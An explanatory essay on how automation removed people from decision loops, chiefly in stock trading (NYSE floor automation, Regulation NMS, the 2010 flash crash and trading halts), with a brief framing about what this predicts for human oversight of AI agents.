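# How trading, aviation and process control took people out of the decision loop, and what that predicts for oversight of AI agents

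## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the decision loop

Over the past half century, stock exchanges, airlines and industrial plants have handed many decisions to computers, such as whether to buy a share at a given price, when to push an aircraft's nose down and how far to open a valve. Engineers speak of a decision loop because control is a cycle in which a system measures the state of the world, selects an action, carries it out and measures again. A person can be in, on or out of this loop.

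An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, using software tools. Agents can already delete files and move money. A common safeguard is per-action approval, in which the agent stops to ask a person before each consequential step. If cost and speed weaken this safeguard, as they weakened human checks in older industries, the harm an agent's mistakes can do will depend on what replaces it.

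### Three positions

A *human in the loop* must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. One example is a programmer who reads every changed line of code before it ships.

Under *supervisory control*, also called having a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An experimental robot arm at MIT in the late 1970s worked this way. When the operator pressed a button, the arm unscrewed a nut from a bolt and put the nut in a box. The operator could press stop or take over the controls at any point.

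When the *human is out of the loop*, no one can affect an individual decision in time. People can only set limits beforehand and review decisions afterwards. Automatic emergency braking in cars is an everyday example. The system has a few hundred milliseconds to act, according to the newsletter article *Tech History*, and a driver needs longer than that.

One machine can move between these positions. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, normally runs under an operator's direct control, but the operator switches it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can track. The boundary between "on" and "out" is also not sharp. *Tech History* puts the time for a veto at half a second for a related family of guns that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, so the operator is formally on the loop but very nearly out of it in practice.

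Being in the loop does not by itself enable a person to prevent harm. C4ISRNET's *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) uses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, as a warning. The operator had to confirm the machine's actions but could not see the dose it actually delivered. Patients developed severe burns while the manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible. Gaube, Langer and colleagues write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to change it. Without these, a person is responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

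The same framework also helps describe people who are out of the loop, because those who no longer take part in individual decisions may still oversee the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, for example, a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-written report. In systemic oversight, a developer notices that accuracy is drifting over many patients and retrains the system. In compliance oversight, a hospital officer enforces the rules that apply to the system. Automation can end real-time oversight without ending the other two.

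### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale with finer distinctions comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They proposed it to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or not, according to a later textbook chapter in O'Reilly's online library.

At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. All five levels keep a human in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out, which is a narrow form of supervisory control. From level 7 upward the computer acts first. Afterwards it always informs the person at level 7, does so only if asked at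 level 8, and decides whether to do so at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the scale originally covered "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers stretched it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. A machine's level depends on how broadly the task is defined. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough, while a car that drives a set course alone is far from autonomous at fetching the groceries. An airliner's autopilot can be at level 7 or above for each movement of the control surfaces and at level 1 for the choice of destination. Anyone who claims that an industry "took people out" therefore has to specify which decision they left.

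### What happens to the person who stands by

Under supervisory control, a machine does the routine work and a person stands ready for the rare failure. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London writing mainly about process plants, explained why this arrangement undermines itself. A designer who automates every task he knows how to automate leaves the operator with the rest, which amounts to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

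An operator who takes over needs manual skill, knowledge of how the plant behaves and a sense of its current state. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may control the plant like a beginner, when something has already gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. People learn how the plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. To get a feel for the current state of the process, operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn, but an operator who must act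 quickly after an alarm has no time to do this.

Watching is no easier, because experiments going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The designer therefore adds an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has stopped working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as they happen, because the firm installed it to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

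Bainbridge's five-page paper reasons from laboratory studies and plant experience. It describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how often that mechanism causes accidents. It recommends a period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice, and automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and inexpensive. Automatic shutdown requires a *safe state*, a condition in which a system can remain without harm. Many plants have a safe state, but an aircraft in flight does not, because someone or something must keep flying it. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued that the plant should not be built.

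*Automation complacency*, the tendency of people to check less when a machine is usually right, can affect even people who have lost none of their skill. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental studies, found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. This suggests that people are dividing limited attention rather than being lazy. Experiments on people who accept wrong AI answers are consistent with this: participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more vivid, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, whose users can tire of approving one request after another.

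### When a human check pays

Some simple arithmetic shows when a firm will keep a person in the loop. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *q* the share of wrong decisions the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from one that slips through, *c* the cost of the review and *d* the cost of the delay. The check pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + *d*

Suppose one decision in a thousand is wrong (*p* = 0.001), the reviewer catches half of those (*q* = 0.5), each uncaught error costs $10,000, and review and delay together cost $1 per decision. The check prevents $5 of expected loss per decision, for a net gain to society of $4. But a firm that bears only a tenth of the loss saves just $0.50 for the $1 it spends, so it drops the check. Keeping the reviewer would make financial sense for the firm only if it bore more than a fifth of the loss.

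Firms often bear only part of the losses they cause. The loss may fall on customers or bystanders who cannot trace it to its source. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so one with $1 billion in assets can pay for at most a tenth of a $10 billion disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds a model of AI deployment around this gap. In the model, spending on verification falls toward the minimum feasible level as liability approaches zero.

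In the model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners pay for verification to stop their AI agents from chasing a proxy score instead of doing useful work, and they do not necessarily buy too little of it. They can buy slightly too much when firms share no common risk, but when firms do share one, moving some money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare. Firms can therefore have good private reasons to control errors that hurt themselves, but weaker reasons to control errors that spread.

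Adding an automated check changes the calculation. The check is usually an *automated limit*, a fixed, machine-enforced rule that blocks or stops an action regardless of what the main system has decided. For example, it might reject any payment above a set amount. Suppose the check catches only 30% of errors but costs a cent per decision, and whether it misses an error is unrelated to whether the human reviewer does.

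| Check | Loss prevented | Cost | Net gain to society | Net gain to a firm bearing a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | $5.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | −$0.50 |
| Automated limit | $3.00 | $0.01 | $2.99 | $0.29 |
| Both | $6.50 | $1.01 | $5.49 | −$0.36 |

The firm buys only the automated limit, although it is the worse detector. Having both checks would have been better for society. If delay is expensive, as it is in a fast market, and brings the total cost of human review to $4, the reviewer alone would still be worth having. But adding a reviewer to the automated limit would prevent only another $3.50 of loss, so even a firm that bore all the damage would be right to drop the reviewer. The removal of a human check is therefore weak evidence of recklessness until one knows what the delay cost and what other checks were in place.

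As a machine improves, *p* falls, and according to Bainbridge's argument and the findings on complacency, *q* tends to fall with it. If the error rate in the example drops to one in ten thousand, the check prevents $0.50 of loss. If the reviewer's catch rate also drops from a half to a tenth, it prevents $0.10. The cost of checking, *c*, depends on the kind of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, treats this cost, more than the frequency of error, as the limit on deployment. Full review can still be worthwhile when software has copied a field from a form, because checking the field costs far less than producing it, but checking a judgement can cost nearly as much as making it.

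The inequality gives an all-or-nothing answer, but real firms often review a sample. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows one reason why, using a conceptual model with no empirical estimates. If *a* is the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, *r* the cost of reviewing one and *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one, the cost per action is *r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*), where *β* represents errors that build on earlier unreviewed errors. If *β* is zero, the firm should review everything when *h* exceeds *r* and nothing otherwise. If *β* is above zero and *h* is below *r*, the unreviewed share that minimizes cost is (*r* − *h*) / 2*βh*, provided this is less than one. For example, if *h* is three tenths of *r* and *β* is 1.5, people should review about one action in five. The model assumes that a reviewed action does no harm (*q* = 1), which is optimistic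 given the evidence on complacency.

### Two readings of where this leads

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to remove human control. They argue that firms that keep strict human oversight of their AI systems would fall behind rivals that cede control, and might become uncompetitive. Close supervision may fail anyway, because AI labour will run too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Financial markets in particular might become too fast for human participants. Beyond control of individual decisions, they worry about whether people will keep a say in what the economy is for.

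Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that market forces will be the main source of control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, so buyers and deployers will demand better. They have little faith in requiring a person to approve every action. In most settings, they argue, that approval either becomes a rubber stamp or puts the product at a disadvantage against less safe competitors. They expect people to keep control through other means, such as audits, monitoring that calls a person when needed, automatic stops at preset thresholds, narrow access rights, and actions that people can reverse.

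Both readings predict that people will mostly stop approving each decision. They disagree about what happens next, and in the cost model's terms, much of that disagreement is over how much of the loss firms bear. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, citing examples such as steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation. They write that these races happened because companies could push the costs onto others, and ended when regulation pushed those costs back onto the companies.

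That concession makes the history of other industries a fair test. If firms bought engineered controls before anyone forced them to, that supports the market version of the second reading. If firms adopted them only after a disaster and on a regulator's orders, Kulveit and colleagues better explain what competition does without regulation, even where the controls worked well.

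## How stock exchanges replaced floor traders with electronic matching

Until late 2006, a person on the trading floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had to handle every market order, which is an order to trade at once at the best available price. After the investor chose the stock and the amount, that person decided who took the other side of the trade and at what price. Exchanges have since handed nearly all of these decisions to software, and the change is recent enough that economists could measure its effects.

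### One order, two methods

The NYSE assigned each stock to a *specialist*, a dealer who ran its auction, kept the book of waiting orders, and traded with their firm's money when buyers and sellers did not arrive at the same time. Brokers acting for clients gathered at the specialist's post.

Suppose an investor wants to buy 1,000 shares immediately. Ann has a standing offer to sell 200 shares at $20.05. Ben offered 300 at the same price two seconds later, and Cara is offering 600 at $20.06.

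On the floor, the specialist reads the order from a screen and calls it out. A broker whose client wants to sell but has not said so publicly offers 300 shares at $20.05. The specialist adds 200 from the firm's inventory, combines these with the 500 from Ann and Ben, records the trade and updates the public quotation. The buyer gets all 1,000 shares at $20.05, perhaps ten seconds after sending the order. Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, use a trade with the same split to show how floor traders and electronic orders could share one side of a deal.

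A *matching engine* is a program that holds the book and pairs the orders itself. Most engines use *price-time priority*, which fills the best-priced order first and, at equal prices, the earliest one. The engine fills Ann's 200 shares, then Ben's 300, then moves up a cent and takes 500 of Cara's 600. It reports the trades and publishes a new best offer of 100 shares at $20.06. This takes a small fraction of a second. The buyer pays $5 more than on the floor because the engine can only use orders that someone has already entered.

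Floor traders also had an advantage over outsiders. Specialists and brokers could act after seeing other people's orders, and Hendershott and Moulton cite research that likens those orders to free options. If the price moved in a floor trader's favour, he could trade against a waiting order, and if it didn't, he could leave the order alone. In 2004, five specialist firms paid more than $240 million to settle charges that included trading ahead of their customers. Floor traders had a stake in the outcome, so their presence was never purely a safeguard.

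### The spread of electronic trading

Automation began with the display of prices. In 1971 the US securities dealers' association launched Nasdaq, a network of screens showing dealers' quotations for stocks that no exchange listed. Brokers still had to telephone a dealer to trade. During the crash of October 1987 many dealers did not answer their phones, and from 1988 they had to take part in a system that filled small orders automatically.

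In the 1990s, *electronic communication networks* such as Island used matching engines to pair customers' orders without a dealer. They grew quickly after 1997, when new rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, brought their prices into Nasdaq's public quotations. Research published in 1994 had found that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Hendershott and Moulton cite this research as evidence of collusion.

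Futures exchanges moved with less pressure from regulators. During 1998, trading in German government bond futures left the London pits almost entirely for a cheaper, screen-based German exchange. London closed its own pits within about two years. In Chicago and New York, CME Group closed most of its futures pits in 2015, when they handled about 1 percent of its futures volume. Ed Tilly, then head of the options exchange Cboe, expected customers to settle the fate of its remaining floor in the same way. "The electronic solution will close the trading floor, not Cboe", he said in Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*

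The NYSE held out longer, although its floor was already losing business. In 1976 it began sending small orders to the specialist's post electronically. Floor traders accounted for 70 percent of volume in 1990–91, 55 percent in 1997 and a little over 20 percent by June 2006, according to figures collected by Hendershott and Moulton. These percentages measure how often someone on the floor was the buyer or the seller. Even when two electronic orders met, a specialist normally still had to execute the trade. From 2000 the exchange allowed automatic execution, but only for orders with a price limit and no more than 1,099 shares, and an investor could not use it twice within 30 seconds.

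One early step clearly helped investors. In 2003 the NYSE stopped relying on specialists to type in the best bid and offer and let software update them whenever the order book changed. The exchange phased in the change stock by stock, so *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, a study co-written by Terrence Hendershott, could separate its effect from other events. In large stocks, the *spread*, the gap between buying and selling prices, narrowed, and people posting quotes lost less to better-informed traders. Trading costs also fell more broadly over these years, but automation was not the only cause, since exchanges began quoting in cents and brokers cut their commissions.

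### A rule that stopped waiting for people

For decades, regulation had protected floor trading. Under a 1978 agreement, US exchanges were supposed to avoid *trade-throughs*, which are trades at a worse price than another market is displaying. The agreement treated a quotation that a computer would honour at once the same as one that a person had to answer. An electronic market offering shares at $20.06 might therefore have to send a buyer's order to a floor displaying $20.05, and both prices could be gone by the time someone there replied.

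In 2005 the SEC adopted *Regulation NMS*. Its Order Protection Rule, Rule 611, required every trading venue to have procedures to prevent trade-throughs, which are trades at a worse price than another venue is displaying. The rule protected only automated quotations. For its quotations to qualify, an exchange had to let customers request immediate execution up to the full displayed size. It then had to execute the order, cancel any remainder, reply to the sender and update its quotation, all automatically and with "no human discretion" after the order arrived. According to the SEC, an automated market typically responded in one second and a manual one in 15. If an exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond, other venues could ignore its prices.

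Manual quotations remained legal but became less valuable, because other markets could ignore them when trading and they no longer earned a share of the fees investors paid for market data. Those fees had brought exchanges and the dealers' association about $394 million in 2004.

The SEC said it wanted better prices, particularly for long-term investors. Its staff had found that about one trade in 40 was made at a price worse than the best one displayed. An early draft of the rule would have kept some protection for manual quotations, but nearly everyone who commented on it wanted only automated quotations protected. Hendershott and Moulton conclude that the final rule effectively ruled out traditional floor trading because people are too slow.

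Commercial pressure also favored automation. Hendershott and Moulton cite evidence that a market attracts more orders when its reported execution speed improves. The NYSE gave three reasons for automating: customers wanted the option of faster execution, volume was growing, and Rule 611 would protect only fast markets. Dan Labovitz, recalling the project in *Markets Media*, stresses volume. He says expanding the floor would have cost too much and no clerk could type 20 keystrokes a second. These causes are hard to separate cleanly by timing, because two floor exchanges announced plans for automatic execution in April 2004, two months after the SEC first published its proposals. Competition had already taken most of the floor's business by then, but specialists kept their hold on execution until the rule made it expensive to keep.

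Trading soon became much faster than human reactions. The SEC revisited the definition of an automated quotation in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016), which notes that the shortest limit anyone had suggested in 2005 was 250 milliseconds. The SEC now had to decide whether an exchange could deliberately delay orders by less than a millisecond and still count as automated, and it decided that an exchange could.

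In *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), the SEC proposed rescinding the rule, arguing that it has raised costs and helped to scatter trading across too many exchanges. Paul Atkins, who dissented from the rule as a commissioner in 2005, now chairs the agency. The proposal came out in June 2026 and the comment period ran to 17 August, according to the law firm Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). Repeal would remove a legal penalty on slow quotations, but it is unlikely to bring specialists back. The SEC's case for repeal depends on markets being fast and well connected enough for brokers to find the best price without the rule.

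### What the Hybrid Market changed

The NYSE responded to Regulation NMS with the Hybrid Market, which it introduced stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. Automatic execution became the default, including for market orders, and its size limit rose from 1,099 shares to a million. An order could now take shares at several prices in turn, as in the matching-engine example. Specialists received their own algorithms so they could keep trading at the new speed.

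The design returned trading to people when a stock's price moved too far too quickly. Automatic execution stopped, and the specialist's auction took over. Just after the launch, stocks stayed in automatic mode 98.9 percent of the time, and in February 2007 the exchange loosened the triggers. In *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) study the NYSE's conversion from 2003 to 2012. They argue that blended automation, meaning automation that preserves a market's existing social structure, makes a market more resilient. Their argument rests largely on a single day's trading in 2010.

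Hendershott and Moulton used the staggered launch to measure its effects. In their 2007 draft, they drew 500 NYSE stocks at random, 50 from each tenth of the market by company size. They paired each with a Nasdaq stock of similar size and share price, and compared the pairs over the 20 trading days before and after the switch. Market-wide events should have affected both stocks in a pair.

*Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (2011) found that the time to fill a market order fell from ten seconds to less than one. An earlier draft, which also counted some orders with price limits, found that the time fell from about seven seconds to two for the largest stocks and from 37 to 16 for the smallest.

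Immediate trading also became more expensive. By the draft's estimate, NYSE spreads rose by 0.53 hundredths of a percent relative to Nasdaq's, almost a tenth of their earlier level. This excludes the smallest fifth of companies, where the data were too noisy to show a clear effect. The increase costs an investor who buys $10,000 of shares and later sells them an extra 53 cents. Over a full year around the launch, NYSE spreads fell, but by less than Nasdaq's.

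Both versions link the extra cost to *adverse selection*, the risk that whoever accepts a standing offer knows something that the person who posted it does not. People who post offers widen the spread to cover the resulting losses. On the floor, traders who met every day could punish anyone who exploited private information, for instance by offering them worse prices the next time. Before the change, trades between floor participants only moved prices less than electronic trades did. Afterwards they moved prices more, which Hendershott and Moulton interpret as a breakdown in cooperation. However, these trades made up less than 2 percent of volume, so they can explain little of the overall increase.

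Hybrid's effect on price efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow available information, is less settled. The 2011 article concludes that Hybrid reduced noise in prices and made them more efficient, but the 2007 draft found no change in efficiency and slightly wider price swings within five-minute periods.

Some investors also gained while others lost. A fund that splits a large order into hundreds of pieces, or trades several stocks together, benefits from quick execution. A small investor wouldn't notice a nine-second wait but still pays the wider spread. In the cost model used earlier, the delay *d* is large for the fund and close to zero for the small investor, but an exchange has to choose one default for both.

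### Two months without a floor

On March 23, 2020, the NYSE closed its trading floor because of COVID-19, while electronic trading continued. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE stocks with similar Nasdaq stocks before and after the closure. Spreads widened on the NYSE, and prices moved further from their estimated true values. These pricing errors grew by 2 to 6 percent, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023).

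The floor reopened in stages, which helped show what its people had contributed. Brokers returned on May 26, while designated market makers, the specialists' successors, stayed remote and the auctions remained electronic (NYSE, 2020). From June 17, some market makers returned to trade manually and run auctions, but the NYSE barred them from accepting spoken bids. Ringgenberg and colleagues use the difference between these stages to argue that people talking face to face pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. In their 2020 working paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, they found the largest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when the work is least routine.

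The NYSE closed its trading floor during the pandemic market panic, which makes the effect of the closure hard to isolate. Comparing NYSE stocks with Nasdaq stocks removes shocks that hit both equally, but the NYSE lists more banks and oil companies, which the pandemic may have affected differently from Nasdaq's technology firms.

Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, studied the same closure and found that closing auctions improved. The NYSE publishes a running estimate of the closing price in the last minutes of the day. While the floor was shut, the gap between the 3:55 pm estimate and the final price shrank by about 31 percent relative to Nasdaq. The share of the final volume already matched by 3:55 pm rose from 56 to 84 percent. Both improvements disappeared once the brokers returned.

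Hu and Murphy blame the brokers' privileges. Ordinary investors had to submit closing orders by 3:50 pm, but floor brokers could enter or change theirs until ten seconds before the close, and the public estimate did not include them until 3:55. The exchange earned an estimated $52 million to $101 million in extra revenue from fees on these late orders in 2018. A later version, *Vestigial Tails?* (2021), found that price changes in the NYSE's closing auction were more likely to reverse than those on Nasdaq, which suggests the auction had pushed prices away from their proper level.

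The two studies measure different things, and both may be right. Floor traders can bring useful information to a trade while the rules that favour them keep information from everyone else. Neither study shows that people on the floor catch a machine's mistakes. The benefit that Ringgenberg and colleagues found comes from floor traders' skill as traders, and its size suggests that the market works slightly worse without them but does not become unsafe.

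### What people at exchanges still do

The NYSE floor held several thousand people as recently as the 1990s and about 500 by 2020, according to Transport Topics' *Bell Rings Again at New York Stock Exchange as Floor Reopens*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) reported that about 80 percent of the exchange's volume was electronic before the pandemic. Even if the floor still handled a fifth of the NYSE's volume, it would handle at most 11 percent of all trading in NYSE-listed stocks, because the SEC found that 47 percent of that trading took place off exchanges in January 2026. The floor's share is probably much smaller, because the SEC counted 16 other stock exchanges that year, none with a trading floor for stocks, and they compete with the NYSE for the remaining volume.

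People remain most involved in auctions, where an exchange gathers many orders and trades them at one price. Designated market makers oversee the opening and closing auctions and can set the price by hand. At the close, floor brokers manually enter 35 percent of orders, according to NYSE figures from 2019 that Hu and Murphy cite. On an average day, the closing auction accounts for 5 to 8 percent of volume in NYSE-listed stocks. These auctions run over minutes, so people have time for judgement that they don't have in a midday trade.

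Exchange staff can also stop the matching system. On July 8, 2015, the NYSE suspended all trading for 3 hours and 38 minutes after a technical fault. Other venues absorbed the business, and the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) found that total volume in NYSE-listed stocks stayed within the normal range. A halted exchange is a safe state in the engineering sense, and halting is less disruptive when rival venues trade the same shares.

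Exchange staff can also undo some trades. A broker whose order executed at an obviously wrong price can ask for a review, normally within 30 minutes. Officials compare the price with a reference, usually the last sale before the error, and may cancel the trade if the gap exceeds a published threshold. A specialist could question an absurd order before executing it, but exchange officials usually see one only after it has traded, unless an automatic halt or a check at the broker stopped it first.

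## The 2010 flash crash and automatic trading halts

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading in one security or a whole market after a set price move. US stock exchanges adopted a market-wide one after the crash of October 1987. By 2010 it required a fall of at least 10 percent in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and after 2:30 pm a 10 percent fall was no longer enough. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow fell to about 9 percent below its previous close, mostly within a few minutes, and then regained much of the loss by 3 pm. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, but a five-second pause in trading on a Chicago futures exchange may have done much to stop the decline.

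### From one sell order to a market without buyers

The standard account is the joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. The agencies released it on September 30, 2010, and it is available on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. The report centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

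Bad economic news from Europe had made markets "skittish all day", as the CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) put it in *Crash Cart*. By mid-afternoon, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to less than half that. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. It used an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the company could instead have negotiated one block sale or had a person manage the trade. Within the previous year, it had made a sale of similar size using manual trading and several algorithms that considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, while the whole order this time took about 20 minutes.

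High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long, were among the first buyers. By 2:41 pm they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they began to sell them, mostly to one another. This raised trading volume, which the selling algorithm used to measure how much the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute would be to sell 900. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 20,000, the target would rise to 1,800, even though no new buyers had arrived.

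In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28 pm, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, under 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 percent.

At 2:45:28 the CME's *Stop Logic* paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can set off the next. Stop Logic detects when such a cascade would push the price too far too fast, and halts trades while letting traders enter and cancel orders. During the pause, selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the algorithm kept selling for about six more minutes.

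Individual shares had no such pause, and the worst of their crisis came after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check for bad data and decide how much risk to take. This was a prudent way for each firm to bring a person back into the loop. But *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the joint report's observation that a liquidity crisis can develop if many participants withdraw at once. Sell orders then reached *stub quotes*, bids as low as a cent that dealers posted only to satisfy a duty to quote some price. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Exchanges later cancelled those trades, but sales at half price fell short of the 60 percent threshold and were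 not cancelled.

### Disputed causes

The CME objected to the emphasis on one customer. It said the order made up less than 9 percent of E-mini volume while it was active, and that more than half of it traded while prices were rising. The joint report's figure of about 35,000 contracts sold by the algorithm before the low is consistent with the second claim. Other investors were also selling heavily. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit", although he thought the order had sent an already weak market into shock.

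Andrei Kirilenko, then the CFTC's chief economist, and three co-authors examined the part played by fast traders in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (2017). They used confidential records showing which account stood behind each E-mini trade, and classified 16 of some 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts did not start the crash, and when prices fell they traded as they had before, holding only small positions for short periods. In an earlier draft, they concluded that this trading had nonetheless made the price swings worse. The programs thus added to the fall while doing what their owners intended them to do on an ordinary day, so checking whether each one was working correctly would not have caught the problem.

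In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with *spoofing*, that is, trying to push the price down by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin rebuilt the E-mini's order book for *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) and thought it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash.

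It is also unclear how much the five-second pause contributed to the recovery. A halt that triggers during a steep fall will often come near the bottom, whether or not it causes the recovery, and there was no E-mini market without a pause for comparison. It is still plausible that the pause helped, because the sellers' machines had been trading faster than buyers could respond to unusually low prices.

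### How the halts work now

In June 2010, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a five-minute trading pause for any large stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger the pause, but only after it had gone through. From April 2013, Limit Up-Limit Down replaced this rule with price bands that block such trades.

If a large company's stock has traded at an average of $40 over the past five minutes, its band for most of the day is 5 percent either side, so no exchange may execute a trade below $38 or above $42. The band moves with the average. If sellers push the lowest offer down to $38, trading can continue at that price for 15 seconds. If buyers absorb those offers or the sellers cancel them within that time, normal trading resumes. Otherwise, the stock's home exchange pauses trading everywhere for at least five minutes, then reopens the stock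 with an auction. Smaller companies' stocks have wider bands.

The market-wide circuit breaker also became more sensitive in 2013. It now measures the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 pm, a fall of 7 percent halts all US stock trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

The CME built Stop Logic before the flash crash, without waiting for a disaster in its own market, which supports the view that firms adopt engineered controls for their own reasons. But the E-mini traded only on the CME, so a pause there stopped the whole market and lost the CME no business to rivals. On May 6 the NYSE's Hybrid system, by contrast, slowed trading in many stocks and handed them to specialists, as designed, while other exchanges kept trading them at worse and worse prices. A pause in stock trading needed every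 exchange to take part, and it took the SEC to arrange that.

### August 2015 and March 2020

On the morning of August 24, 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped about 5 percent within minutes of opening. The drop was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities, according to the SEC's research note about that day. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about 26 percent, roughly five times as much as the index.

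A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because professional traders buy the fund when it is cheap and sell the shares it owns. That morning many NYSE stocks opened late, partly because market makers were setting opening prices by hand, and trading in others was paused. Traders could neither value the funds with confidence nor sell the underlying shares, so they stopped buying. The funds' prices fell to the limits of their own bands, and trading in them paused too. Some funds reopened in thin auctions at distorted prices, and the next band was centred on the distorted price. When the price rose back towards a sensible level, it hit the upper limit and trading stopped again. The exchanges later changed their reopening rules so that a pause lasts longer if the auction price is too far from the last one.

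When other securities that depend on a share's price are still trading, halting only that share is less safe than halting the whole market. The 2015 rules treated each security separately, and the damage came from the links between their prices.

The market-wide circuit breaker had its first real test under the new thresholds in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. It halted trading for 15 minutes on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, each time at the 7 percent level, and losses never reached 13 percent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. It found no significant *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before an approaching halt and so trigger it. The halts did not stop prices from falling, since investors had good reason to think companies were worth less. On March 16 the index closed 12 percent down.

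China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if a major share index moved 5 percent and closed the market for the day if the index moved 7 percent. On January 7 the index reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, investors hurried to sell while they could, and the index reached the second threshold in only a minute or two. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days. China's thresholds were 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the United States.

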